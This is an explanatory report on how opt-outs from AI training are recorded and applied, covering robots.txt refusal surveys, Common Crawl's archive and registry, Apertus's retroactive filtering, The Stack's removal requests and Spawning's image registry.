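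Perplexity's answers contained details served to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but none served to a browser. This is weak evidence in Perplexity's favour for 2026, but it does not show who sent the requests Cloudflare saw in 2025.

After two months, Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and disallowed crawlers on the other ten with robots.txt. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content from either group. The crawlers may still have obeyed robots.txt, since the companies or their search suppliers already had the pages. The experiment tested retrieval and ran for only a few weeks after these changes, but the researchers think a longer version could trace pages into training.

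### How many sites refuse

The share of sites that refuse AI training depends heavily on which sites researchers count.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, drew wide attention to these refusals. It examined monthly copies of robots.txt, from January 2016 to April 2024, for websites in three large training datasets. In the last year of that period, the share of the datasets' text under restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5%. For text from the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter. Liu and colleagues later estimated that the audit's software misread about 10% of the files, an error that Longpre and colleagues have since corrected.

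More recent surveys cover different groups of sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled startups, which usually want AI systems to find them. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers popular landing pages. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, covers publishers. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers, and Zyte sells web scraping.

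| Sites surveyed in 2026 | Share that refuse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries | 1.3% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| 569 startup websites | 3.2% block a training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
| 11,100 popular landing pages | 12.7% block AI crawlers by name | Zyte |
| 504 publishers | 38.1% block GPTBot | IPTC |

Zyte says another 27.2% of the sites it surveyed block all bots. The same survey found a blanket refusal on only 1.4%, so the larger figure probably includes sites that block bots from just a few folders. Lawenda's figure is likely too low because his lists of sites came from Common Crawl and so leave out many that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of the Slovak sites on his list.

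People who object to AI crawlers may not have refused them, because they don't know how or their web host doesn't let them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it, but many artists can't edit the file. The researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters were on eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on.

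Some sites also withdraw their opt-outs. Liu and colleagues found 484 popular sites that stopped blocking GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

### Refusals with gaps

Many refusals cover only some of the companies that might train on a site. Lawenda found that among Central European sites that block AI crawlers by name, 20% to 42% name only one company's crawlers, depending on the country. IPTC found that 14% of the publishers blocking GPTBot do not block ClaudeBot.

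Some of these differences are deliberate, as when a publisher licenses its articles to one developer, but others look like mistakes. Cui and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's crawler and its rules for Common Crawl's. If a site blocks the company's crawler but allows Common Crawl's, the company can still get the pages from Common Crawl's archive.

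A site can also refuse crawlers without leaving a record that others can read later. In October 2024, according to Liu and colleagues, 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites had servers that blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names, but only 35 of those sites named the crawlers in robots.txt. Blocking is stronger than a robots.txt request during the crawl, but a curator who later checks old pages against robots.txt would find no refusal naming Anthropic on the other 1,398 sites. If the server also answers the request for robots.txt with a "403 forbidden" error, the crawling standard allows crawlers to treat the site as open.

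### How refused pages reach developers who obey

Pages from sites that restrict AI training can enter a dataset even if every crawler obeys the sites' signals. Cui and colleagues found text from such sites in FineWeb, a widely used dataset built from Common Crawl's pages. The sites may have blocked other crawlers but not Common Crawl's CCBot, or added their restrictions only after CCBot had visited.

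A crawler that ignores opt-outs creates the same problem for sites that refused all crawlers in time. Suppose GPTBot and ClaudeBot both stay away from the photographer's site, but another scraper copies her portraits and publishes them in a dataset. Any developer can then download the portraits without visiting her server. Her log will show that OpenAI and Anthropic complied fully, whether or not either company uses the dataset. In the test where seven of nine crawlers obeyed, the two that didn't would have been enough to cause this problem.

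Checking current opt-outs before training would catch the portraits only if the scraper kept their original URLs. If it published just the pictures, the developer would have to recognise the portraits from the images alone.

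## Old crawls: Common Crawl's archive and the Apertus model

Many sites opt out after crawlers have already copied their pages. A newspaper that closed its site to AI crawlers in 2023 may have ten years of articles in archives that developers still use. Common Crawl excludes such a site from new crawls but has mostly left its old files unchanged. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, went through twelve years of crawls and removed pages from sites that had since opted out.

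### Why a page is hard to remove from the archive

Common Crawl released a new crawl every month from August 2025 to October 2026. The June 2026 crawl contains 2.10 billion pages, including 479 million at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Common Crawl, 2026). The other 77% were at addresses it had crawled before, so a page that has been online for years may be in dozens of crawls. If the page's owner blocks Common Crawl's crawler today, the next crawl will leave the page out, but any copies in earlier crawls will remain.

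The June crawl consists of 100,000 WARC files, which hold the servers' full responses and average 21,000 pages and 0.9 gigabytes each. To delete one page, Common Crawl would have to rewrite the WARC file that contains it, rewrite the corresponding plain-text and metadata files, and correct the index that gives each page's position. It would also have to repeat the deletion in any second copy it hosts, such as the one of the April 2026 crawl.

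For a single page, this involves only about 90 gigabytes of WARC files, even if the page appears in 100 crawls. But a large publisher's articles could be spread over most of the files in every crawl, and the June crawl's WARC files alone total about 91 terabytes.

### What happened to the removal requests

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and the Danish Rights Alliance made the same request for Danish publishers. Common Crawl agreed to the Times's request and confirmed the alliance's. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that The Atlantic found material from both still available in November 2025. The Atlantic's Alex Reisner also found millions of paywalled articles in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

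The Atlantic wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied the accusation and said the crawler doesn't go behind paywalls, but he confirmed that the old files stay as they are, writing that Common Crawl can't edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher objects, Common Crawl instead leaves its addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools and indexes. A publisher that searches for its own pages may therefore see "no captures" while the pages are still in the files. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether Common Crawl made this clear to the publishers who wrote to it.

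Hiding a page in the index does little to keep it out of training data. People need the index to find a single article, but developers who want billions of pages can download every file on the published list without it.

Skrenta's argument is also more about cost and policy than what is technically possible. Common Crawl's terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time. On the day of The Atlantic's article, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced that Common Crawl had removed 2 million news articles at its request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. If Common Crawl deleted those articles from the stored files, it could do the same for other publishers, but if it only hid them in the index, anyone who downloads the files still gets them.

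Complaints continued in 2026. In April, the News Media Alliance, a US trade body, wrote to Common Crawl that some members had requested removal more than two and a half years earlier, without result (*Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, 2026). Another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. Its lawyers wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter to Tobitt. Both groups have an interest in making these complaints, because they represent publishers who want AI developers to pay them. But Skrenta had already written that nobody at Common Crawl ever claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete".

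### The opt-out registry

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-out requests it receives in a list called the Opt-Out Registry, explaining that many users of its data did not know about them. By June 2026 the list included the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covered more than 900 news sites. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the Alliance's letter had asked Common Crawl to add sites belonging to 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

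Common Crawl's own crawler uses the registry as a suppression list. For everyone else it is only a notice, so a developer has to find the list and remove the domains from data that still contains them. The News Media Alliance complained that Common Crawl tells users only that the sites "have specifically requested to be excluded from our crawls", which mentions crawling but not training. It asked for an explicit warning against using the pages for AI, a ban on AI use in the terms of use, and prompt deletion of stored pages on request. In the June quarterly update *Common Crawl Foundation*, Skrenta (2026) wrote that the organisation was still refining the registry.

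Even a willing developer may have trouble applying such requests automatically. The list attached to the Alliance's letter includes "fandom.com and all of its subdomains", "outdoorchannel.com/default.aspx" and, for the owner of The Boston Globe, "all BGMP mobile applications". A program that matched domain names exactly would miss the Fandom and Outdoor Channel sites unless someone cleaned up the entries first. The apps entry doesn't correspond to any web address.

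### Why deletion at the source is not enough

Suppose Common Crawl collected a newspaper article in 2019, and FineWeb's curators extracted its text and then selected it for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages. Both datasets contain their own copies of the article, so deleting it from Common Crawl's files in 2026 would not change either dataset.

The same article can also enter a model's training data through several datasets. Apertus's English web text came from FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu, which all derive from Common Crawl and partly overlap, so removing an article from one would not necessarily remove it from the training data.

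Deletion also doesn't affect finished models such as GPT-3. According to the New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, Common Crawl made up 60% of that model's training mix. Deleting material from Common Crawl's archive helps with future datasets if their curators start from its current files. For existing datasets, someone has to apply the opt-out directly.

### How Apertus applied new refusals to old pages

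Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained each on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They explain their retroactive filtering in the technical report, *Apertus* (2025):

1. They ranked domains by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones.
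2. They retrieved each domain's robots.txt as of January 2025. This produced fewer than two million files, because the two lists overlapped and some sites had gone offline.
3. They looked for rules addressed to a list of AI crawlers.
4. If the rules blocked content, they removed it from all crawls between 2013 and 2024, even if the site had allowed crawling at the time.
5. If a domain had no robots.txt available, they kept its pages.

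The filter removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. The developers also applied it to their mathematical web pages. For code, they relied on permissive licences and a dataset that already excluded files whose owners had opted out.

Suppose Common Crawl copied the photographer's essay about portraiture in 2016 and 2021, and she blocked GPTBot in June 2024. A curator who follows only the rules in force at the time of each crawl would keep both copies. The Apertus filter would remove both. Read strictly, her rule applies only to OpenAI's crawler, not to a group of Swiss researchers, but the developers treated refusals to well-known AI crawlers as refusals of AI training more generally.

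The essay would be removed only if her domain was among the two million. The June 2026 crawl covered 33.6 million registered domains, so a small personal site could easily fall outside the ranking. Starting with the largest sources efficiently finds most of the refused text, but it does little for people with small sites.

The list of crawlers also needs updating. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), a related study by Swiss researchers, checked for rules naming 11 crawlers or AI labels, as well as rules for all crawlers. The shared training signal of October 2026 uses a name that didn't exist at the time of the study, so a developer who used the same list in 2027 would miss a site that opted out of training only through the new signal.

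### The data compliance gap

Developers have less reason to copy this method if it makes their models much worse. Fan and colleagues measured this effect as a *data compliance gap*, the difference in test performance between two models trained the same way, one on a full dataset and the other on that dataset without the pages that robots.txt disallows.

One experiment compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The first used the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the second used a version filtered by the opt-out rules in force in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. On ten general tests, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%.

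The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question. On the other nine tests, the filtered model averaged 0.3 points less than the full model. Each dataset had only one training run, so neither difference means much, and any general loss was too small for this experiment to detect.

The filtered model did noticeably worse on factual questions that depend on information from tables, lists and databases, and on those that use claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think the first weakness comes from the missing science and medical pages and the second from missing newspaper articles.

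They also tested what would happen if many more news publishers opted out. They took 1,158 publishers out of the filtered dataset, which removed about another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model on the rest. That model averaged 42.6% on the general tests. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, probably because other sites had republished the news or reported the same facts.

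Medicine was the clearest exception. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on filtered data and added pages from refusing sites only in the last phase. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the results were:

| Data in the last phase | Biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| With refused news pages | 61.2% | 44.7% |
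| With refused medical pages | 63.0% | 46.9% |
| With refused maths and science pages | 61.6% | 45.6% |

The medical pages improved both scores more than the other additions did, so the effect is probably real, but it may be partly due to the amount of text. The medical sites on the researchers' list contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science.

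### Whether the result holds for larger models

Larger models memorise more of their training data, and faster, so they may learn something from a rare page that a small model would forget. If so, the gap would grow with model size. Fan and colleagues also note that their models were too small to properly test mathematical and scientific reasoning, where refused pages might matter more.

Their results for longer training are mixed. The benefit of medical pages on the health and science claims rose from 0.6 points after 100 billion tokens to 2.4 points after 1.7 trillion. On PubMedQA, the medical pages didn't help in the shorter run. But across all the factual questions, the researchers found that the gap became less prominent with longer training. All of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

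Apertus shows that a 70-billion-parameter model can be built from filtered data, but not how much better it would have been with the refused pages. Measuring that would require training a second model on unfiltered data, which would take about 7,000 times as much computation as one of the 100-billion-token runs, estimated roughly by multiplying parameters by tokens. The near-zero gap is reasonable evidence about small, general-purpose models and the refusals of January 2025, but much weaker evidence about large models, medical uses or a web where many more sites refuse.

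### Pages that retroactive filtering misses

Copies on other sites are the largest measured weakness. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared 50 consecutive words with a page on the New York Times site. These made up 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, a drop of only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles, some on personal blogs that don't block crawlers. Others were legitimate quotations, so the figures overstate the number of unauthorised copies.

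These copies also help explain why filtering lowers test scores so little. If a model can learn the same facts from a blog that republished an article, removing the newspaper's own page hardly affects the model's scores. A near-zero gap is good news for a developer who wants to respect opt-outs, but it also partly reflects how much of the newspaper's material remains in the training data.

Filtering reduced memorisation slightly. When the researchers gave each model the opening of a Times article, the longest exact match with the rest of the article scored an average of 23.1 for the model trained on the full data and 21.3 for the one trained on filtered data. As a further protection, Apertus's developers left about 2% of tokens out of the calculation from which the model learns. This makes it harder for the model to repeat a long passage word for word, but it still learns from the page.

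The date of a refusal and the survival of the site matter too. For the photographer's essay, assuming that Common Crawl collected it in 2019 and that her site is large enough for the Apertus check, the outcomes would be:

| What happened to her site or essay | Common Crawl's 2019 files | Apertus's training data |
|---|---|---|
| She blocked AI crawlers in 2024 | Essay stays | Essay removed |
| She blocked them in March 2025 | Essay stays | Essay stays |
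| She blocked them in 2023, and the site closed in 2024 | Essay stays | Essay stays |
| She blocked them in 2024, but a blog that allows crawling had republished the essay | Both copies stay | The blog's copy stays |

Of these failures, the one caused by a site closing is the easiest to fix, because Common Crawl stores robots.txt files alongside the pages in its crawls. The Internet Archive also has copies, which Fan and colleagues used to trace the rules of large sites month by month from 2016 to 2025. That record has gaps, since they could not get The Guardian's file this way. The registry could fill some of the gaps for publishers that have sent Common Crawl a legal request, because its entries don't depend on a publisher's site staying online.

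Finding later refusals requires a new check, and the Apertus developers point to published filtering tools for this. A developer who reused their filtered dataset for a 2027 model without checking again would be following two-year-old refusals. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* recommended in 2024 that AI developers create or support intermediaries to filter Common Crawl and keep the filters up to date. Such an intermediary could check current robots.txt files, saved copies and the registry for everyone, though each developer would still have to download the new version before training.

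## The Stack: removal requests carried from one dataset version to the next

The Apertus developers had to infer refusals from robots.txt files that site owners had written for other companies' crawlers. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, lets people opt out of its dataset, The Stack, directly. The Stack contains source code from GitHub, where programmers publish projects in folders called repositories. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) promised to store each valid removal request so that the code would stay out of later versions. They also required everyone who downloaded the dataset to move to newer versions as these came out.

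BigCode seems to have kept the requests. But it went more than three years without applying new ones to the first edition of the dataset, and developers kept training models on that edition.

### Filing a request

Suppose a programmer with the username mira published a tide calculator on GitHub in 2020, under a permissive licence that lets others reuse the code with few conditions. BigCode would have downloaded it between November 2021 and June 2022, as one of 137 million repositories.

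To opt out, Mira enters her username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?", which searches BigCode's list of repositories for each version. If it finds hers, it links to a ready-made request on GitHub, which she can send in two clicks, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). BigCode validates the request by automatically checking that her username matches the owner's. The original process used a form and a manual check, and users could only opt out all their public repositories together. Under the current process, described in BigCode's *Datasets*, she can choose particular repositories and add her commits (saved changes to code) and issues (bug reports and discussions).

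BigCode stores valid removal requests with pointers to the code, and these records form a suppression list. Mira's entry identifies a repository, so her opt-out is location-based. But because BigCode holds the record, her opt-out can remain on record even if the repository no longer exists.

Only a repository's owner can file a removal request. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the open-source project NixOS objected to the use of their work but had no authority to opt out the organisation's repositories. Another member, who was happy for models to learn from his own contributions, offered to put the question to the project's steering committee. Any decision the committee makes will apply to both of them. Someone who has deleted their GitHub account can no longer use it to prove ownership and would have to email BigCode.

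### Cut-off dates and the models trained after them

BigCode first acted on removal requests in v1.1, released in December 2022. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on a small model from the same project, nine people who owned 299 repositories had asked in time. BigCode had already left out 161 of these repositories because they had no permissive licence, so the requests removed the other 138. *SantaCoder* gives the cut-off as 31 October, but BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives 15 November, the day BigCode announced the lookup tool. If the earlier date is right, anyone who learned of the dataset through the tool was too late for v1.1.

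Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe the next edition and the models trained on it.

| Version | Cut-off for requests | Requests applied | BigCode model |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 (December 2022) | 31 October or 15 November 2022 | 9 people, 138 repositories | SantaCoder |
| v1.2 (March 2023) | 9 February 2023 | 44 people by then | StarCoder |
| v2.0 (2024) | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations, 1,561 repositories | StarCoder2 |
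| v1.3 (2026) | 29 July 2026 | No count given | None |

The requests applied to v2.0 removed only 22,066 files, or about 0.003% of the code. Hughes and colleagues report that none of the 50 people in their interviews and workshops wanted to opt out. However, they recruited participants through research organisations and open-data events, so the group probably favoured sharing. Many other programmers may not have known about the dataset.

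Suppose Mira sends her request on 1 March 2023. BigCode releases v1.2 on 20 March with her calculator still in it, because the cut-off was three weeks before she asked. StarCoder, released in May, is trained on that version, so her request has no effect on the model even though she sent it two months before the release. BigCode can still leave her code out of the next dataset.

### The move to Software Heritage

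For v2.0, BigCode stopped downloading repositories directly from GitHub and took them from a September 2023 snapshot of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that crawls and preserves source code. It also began to include files with no licence. Some of the 161 repositories that BigCode had left out in 2022 may have had no licence. If so, their files now qualified, and only the owners' old requests could keep them out.

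Lozhkov and colleagues announced the coming training run on X, added the new repositories to the lookup tool and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to respond. They don't say whether the 91 users and organisations they then removed include those who had opted out of earlier versions. Given BigCode's promise, the 91 probably do, but the total could be made up of 44 earlier opt-outs and 47 new ones, or of 91 new ones.

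They also don't explain how they matched requests to repositories in the archive. If Mira had changed her username to mira-codes, a search for "mira/tides" could miss the repository, but GitHub's numeric repository ID would still match. Deleting the repository instead of filing a request might not have kept it out of the dataset, since Software Heritage may already have archived it.

BigCode applied the requests to source code, issues and proposed code changes, but not to the documentation it also used to train StarCoder2. Some of that documentation came from services that distribute software packages, such as PyPI. If Mira's calculator was popular there, StarCoder2 could have trained on its manual even though BigCode had removed the code.

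### Forks and copies

Anyone on GitHub can *fork* a public repository, which means copying it to their own account. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that a removal request covers only individual repositories, so copies under other accounts are hard to eliminate.

How BigCode removes duplicates determines what happens to those copies. For v2.0, it kept one file from each group of near-identical files, preferring repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks. Suppose Otto has copied the calculator, and his version has 300 stars to Mira's 20. BigCode keeps Otto's files, and her removal request doesn't affect them.

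If Mira's version is the more popular one, the order of the steps matters, as it does for web pages. Otto's copy survives if BigCode applies her opt-out before removing duplicates, but neither version survives if it removes duplicates first. Lozhkov and colleagues list opt-outs as the last step, which suggests that BigCode removes duplicates first, as Mira would prefer. That order gives the least protection to authors whose code became better known under someone else's name.

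Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the latest edition, whose full corpus lists every repository containing each unique file and labels groups of near-duplicates. With that list, Hugging Face could trace and remove every copy of the calculator, turning Mira's request into a work-based opt-out, but it doesn't say that it does this.

Removing every match would also remove too much. Many repositories include other people's code, so if Mira's project contained a widely used charting library, her request would delete that library from thousands of projects whose owners never objected. Hugging Face would first have to work out which files she wrote. Its records of when each repository was created would help, but the oldest copy on GitHub is not always the original.

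### The duty to update

BigCode's terms are meant to extend removals to copies that other people hold. Anyone who downloads the first edition agrees to update it to "the most recent usable version" and to impose the same terms on anyone they share it with. They also give BigCode their email address so it can tell them when that version changes. The v2 terms include a similar duty to update. This goes further than Common Crawl's registry, which only notifies users of refusals.

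No technical mechanism enforces the duty. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode can't see which version is on someone's computer. It could withdraw access or perhaps sue for breach of contract, but neither would delete copies already downloaded. The clause sets no deadline, and it applies to the dataset rather than to models already trained on it.

Old versions can also stay available from the source. In *Legal issue(s)* (arborelia), a programmer complained that the lookup tool showed a repository as removed in v2.1 while Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, the version used for StarCoder2. A user of the dataset replied with a promise to leave the repository out of the models they were training, but this protects the code only in those models.

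The duty to update also helps only if BigCode publishes updates. Kocetkov and colleagues planned one every three months, though they warned the schedule might change. They also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its existing form if BigCode could no longer maintain it. The cut-offs for v1.2 and v1.3 are almost three and a half years apart, enough time for 13 updates at the planned pace.

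*EngGPT2* (March 2026) describes a language model trained partly on a processed form of v1.2 that excludes only requests made by 9 February 2023. Because of this delay, Mira's calculator could have been in the model's training data three years after she opted out. The developers may not have broken the terms, because v1.2 was still the newest release of the first edition. It's unclear whether the duty to update required them to switch to v2, which had separate terms.

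Developers may also not realise how old the opt-outs are. The EngGPT2 report describes The Stack as regularly updated to process removal requests, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, describes v2 similarly.

Removals from v2 don't automatically reach copies that other groups keep. The Common Pile project, which collects openly licensed text, has a copy of v2 with 218 million documents and used filtered versions of that copy to train a model called Comma.

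### Version 3 and the late update to version 1

Hugging Face's code research team made v3, which came out in 2026. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the dataset had gone years without an update. The team crawled GitHub directly and finished on 7 August 2025, with 224 million repositories. It skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which excluded many copies but not those uploaded as new projects.

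Hugging Face says it applied opt-outs before the release and will remove further repositories before each patch release. It gives no cut-off date or count of removals, so outsiders can't tell how many of BigCode's older requests it carried over.

In one respect, v3 protects programmers less than the earlier editions did. Hugging Face released it under a licence that requires users to credit the source, but its documentation mentions no duty to update. Another user has already posted a copy of v3.0, which later removals by Hugging Face won't change. The v3 dataset also contains the code itself, whereas v2 listed only file identifiers and users had to fetch the contents from Software Heritage, which could in principle have withheld a file after an opt-out.

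BigCode also updated the first edition, removing from v1.3 every repository whose owner had opted out before 29 July 2026. If that includes the requests from 2023, as the wording implies, the record survived more than three years of inactivity. It also removed the repositories of users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub, which helps people who deleted their accounts and could no longer file a request. The update came late but still matters, because the dataset card shows 23,755 downloads in a single month.

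The date of Mira's request determines which versions and models contain her calculator. This table assumes that BigCode and Hugging Face applied every stored request and that nobody had copied her code:

| Version or model | Request on 1 February 2023 | Request on 1 March 2023 | Request on 1 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 and StarCoder | Excluded | Included | Included |
| v2.0 and StarCoder2 | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
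| v1.3 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| v3.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

BigCode had trained StarCoder2 by March 2024. A removal request that month would keep the calculator out of later datasets, but it would not remove the calculator's influence from StarCoder2 or models derived from it.

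## Spawning's registry and the LAION image datasets

The second edition of The Stack listed file identifiers, and its users fetched the code from a single archive. Users of LAION-5B, the table of 5.8 billion image links used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, download each picture from the server that hosts it. LAION took the links from pages that Common Crawl had collected by September 2022, but a developer who downloads the pictures in 2026 can still check whether their owners have opted out since then.

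Spawning built its Do Not Train Registry around that later check. The registry collected tens of millions of opt-outs within months, but it depended on one small company to run it and on developers to consult it.

### What a link leads to years later

Suppose LAION's table includes the address of the photographer's portrait. What a developer ends up with depends on when the download takes place:

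| What has happened at the address since 2022 | Developer downloads in 2026 | Developer reuses pictures downloaded in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The site closed | Gets nothing | Has the portrait |
| A landscape replaced the portrait | Gets the landscape with the portrait's caption | Has the portrait |
| The photographer added a refusal | Skips the portrait, if the software checks | Has the portrait |
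| Nothing | Gets the portrait | Has the portrait |

A developer can catch the swapped picture by comparing hashes. In early 2023 LAION computed a hash of each image to prevent anyone from adding false pictures to the dataset by changing what a link led to. Comparing hashes doesn't help with the last column, because the pictures are already on the developer's computers.

Spawning proposed a file called ai.txt in 2023 to handle opt-outs made after the crawl. It sits on the photographer's server like robots.txt, but software reads it just before downloading a picture. If her site closes, both the file and the picture at that address disappear. Her essay isn't protected this way, because Common Crawl's archive keeps its own copy.

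Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues that developers should check opt-outs at the time of training, because people change their minds and a dataset may sit unused for years. As support, it notes that a German court, ruling on a photographer's lawsuit against LAION, treated building a dataset and training on it as separate steps.

### How artists registered their pictures

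An artist could add pictures to the registry in several ways. The website Have I Been Trained? let her search LAION-5B and mark her own images. She could also register her whole domain, including later uploads, by sending an email from an official address at that domain. A browser extension let her register a picture she found on someone else's site, such as a copy on Instagram.

The registry stored web addresses and domains. Developers sent it the addresses in their dataset in large batches, and it returned the opt-outs. Spawning's datadiligence package made these queries and checked for several other kinds of refusal. It did not check robots.txt because, Spawning explained, those rules target particular crawlers rather than AI training. A developer who relied only on the package would have missed the most common type of opt-out on the web.

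Most entries came from companies. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), people had opted out just over 40,000 works through the search site by March 2023. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, accounted for the other 79 million. So individuals made about one in 2,000 of the opt-outs. This fits the complaint in *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* that opt-outs shift the developers' burden onto artists, since few artists took on the work.

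The registry later grew much larger. Shutterstock's domain entry alone covers more than 400 million addresses, and the company uploads about 200,000 new images a day, according to *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a study for the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO). Unlike the earlier total of 80 million, which counted images in LAION-5B, the 400 million includes everything on Shutterstock's site, whether or not LAION ever linked to it.

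### What an address leaves out

Spawning acknowledged the main weakness of this design, writing that there was no effective way to tell developers "never use any image that looks exactly like this one". To cover the portrait on 21 sites, the photographer would have to find and register all 21 addresses. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) lists the impossibility of opting out such copies as its first objection to opt-outs.

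Registering a domain saves work, but it doesn't cover a video that the photographer embeds from YouTube or pictures that her site loads from a separate image-hosting service. An entry for a single address can stop covering the portrait when she reorganises her site, because the portrait's new address isn't on the list. The old entry then opts out whatever picture next appears at the old address.

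### Stability AI's promise for Stable Diffusion 3

In December 2022, Spawning announced that Stability AI would take the opt-outs into account when training Stable Diffusion 3. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to opt out. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* put the 80 million opt-outs at about 3% of the more than two billion LAION images that Stable Diffusion used. If the opted-out images were spread across all of LAION-5B, the share would be nearer 1.4%.

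Stability AI repeated the promise in stronger terms that July. Brooks (2023), the company's head of public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, that it would honour "over 160 million opt-out requests" in training new Stable Diffusion models. That is twice the March total, so the company seems to have accepted requests that arrived after the deadline. He also didn't limit the promise to version 3.

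The evidence that Stability AI kept the promise is weak. EUIPO reports that the developers excluded registered media from Stable Diffusion 3, but its only source is a blog post by Spawning. The technical paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), lists filters for sexual content, low aesthetic scores and duplicates, but not for opt-outs. In its model card for the smaller, downloadable version, Stability AI says only that it trained the model on a billion images, using synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

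None of this shows that Stability AI broke its promise. The paper's list covers filters meant to limit what the model can do, and the company could have removed opted-out addresses before downloading anything. It had made the promise publicly, and keeping it would have meant losing only a few per cent of its images. But without a list of the training images, or even a count of those removed, outsiders can't confirm that the company kept its promise.

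Stability AI's duplicate filter grouped pictures that looked alike or had similar content, so the company already had the means to extend an opt-out from one URL to copies elsewhere by dropping the whole group.

Even less information is available about the next version, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much developers disclose, found no training code and a model card that mainly explains how to run the model. Even if Stability AI kept its promise, that promise never applied to other people who adapt its models. Anyone can download an open model and train it further on the photographer's portraits without consulting the registry.

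### Bitkom's objections

*TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital trade association Bitkom, criticises the registry on several grounds. Bitkom's members include almost all the large international technology companies, some of which would have to check the registry.

Bitkom objects that looking up each item adds delay and can't scale to the whole web. At a tenth of a second per lookup, checking LAION-5B one address at a time would take 18 years. If a developer instead sent batches of 1,000 addresses, with each batch taking a second and 20 running at once, the job would take just over three days. Domain entries are even easier to check because a developer can save the list and compare addresses against it locally. Delay is therefore a weak objection to a registry that accepts batches, at least for a dataset of this size.

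The association also says the registry has no robust check of identity or ownership, so anyone could register someone else's pictures. Spawning, however, told artists in 2023 that it had reviewed every claim manually, and EUIPO describes emails with individual creators, comparisons with works they submitted and formal agreements with organisations. The study calls this process informal and resource-intensive. At five minutes per claim, 40,000 claims would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work. Spawning could manage that for the first deadline, but not for millions of individual artists.

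A mistaken entry does limited harm to a developer, who loses one picture out of billions. It matters more to an artist who wants to license her work and finds that a stranger has opted it out.

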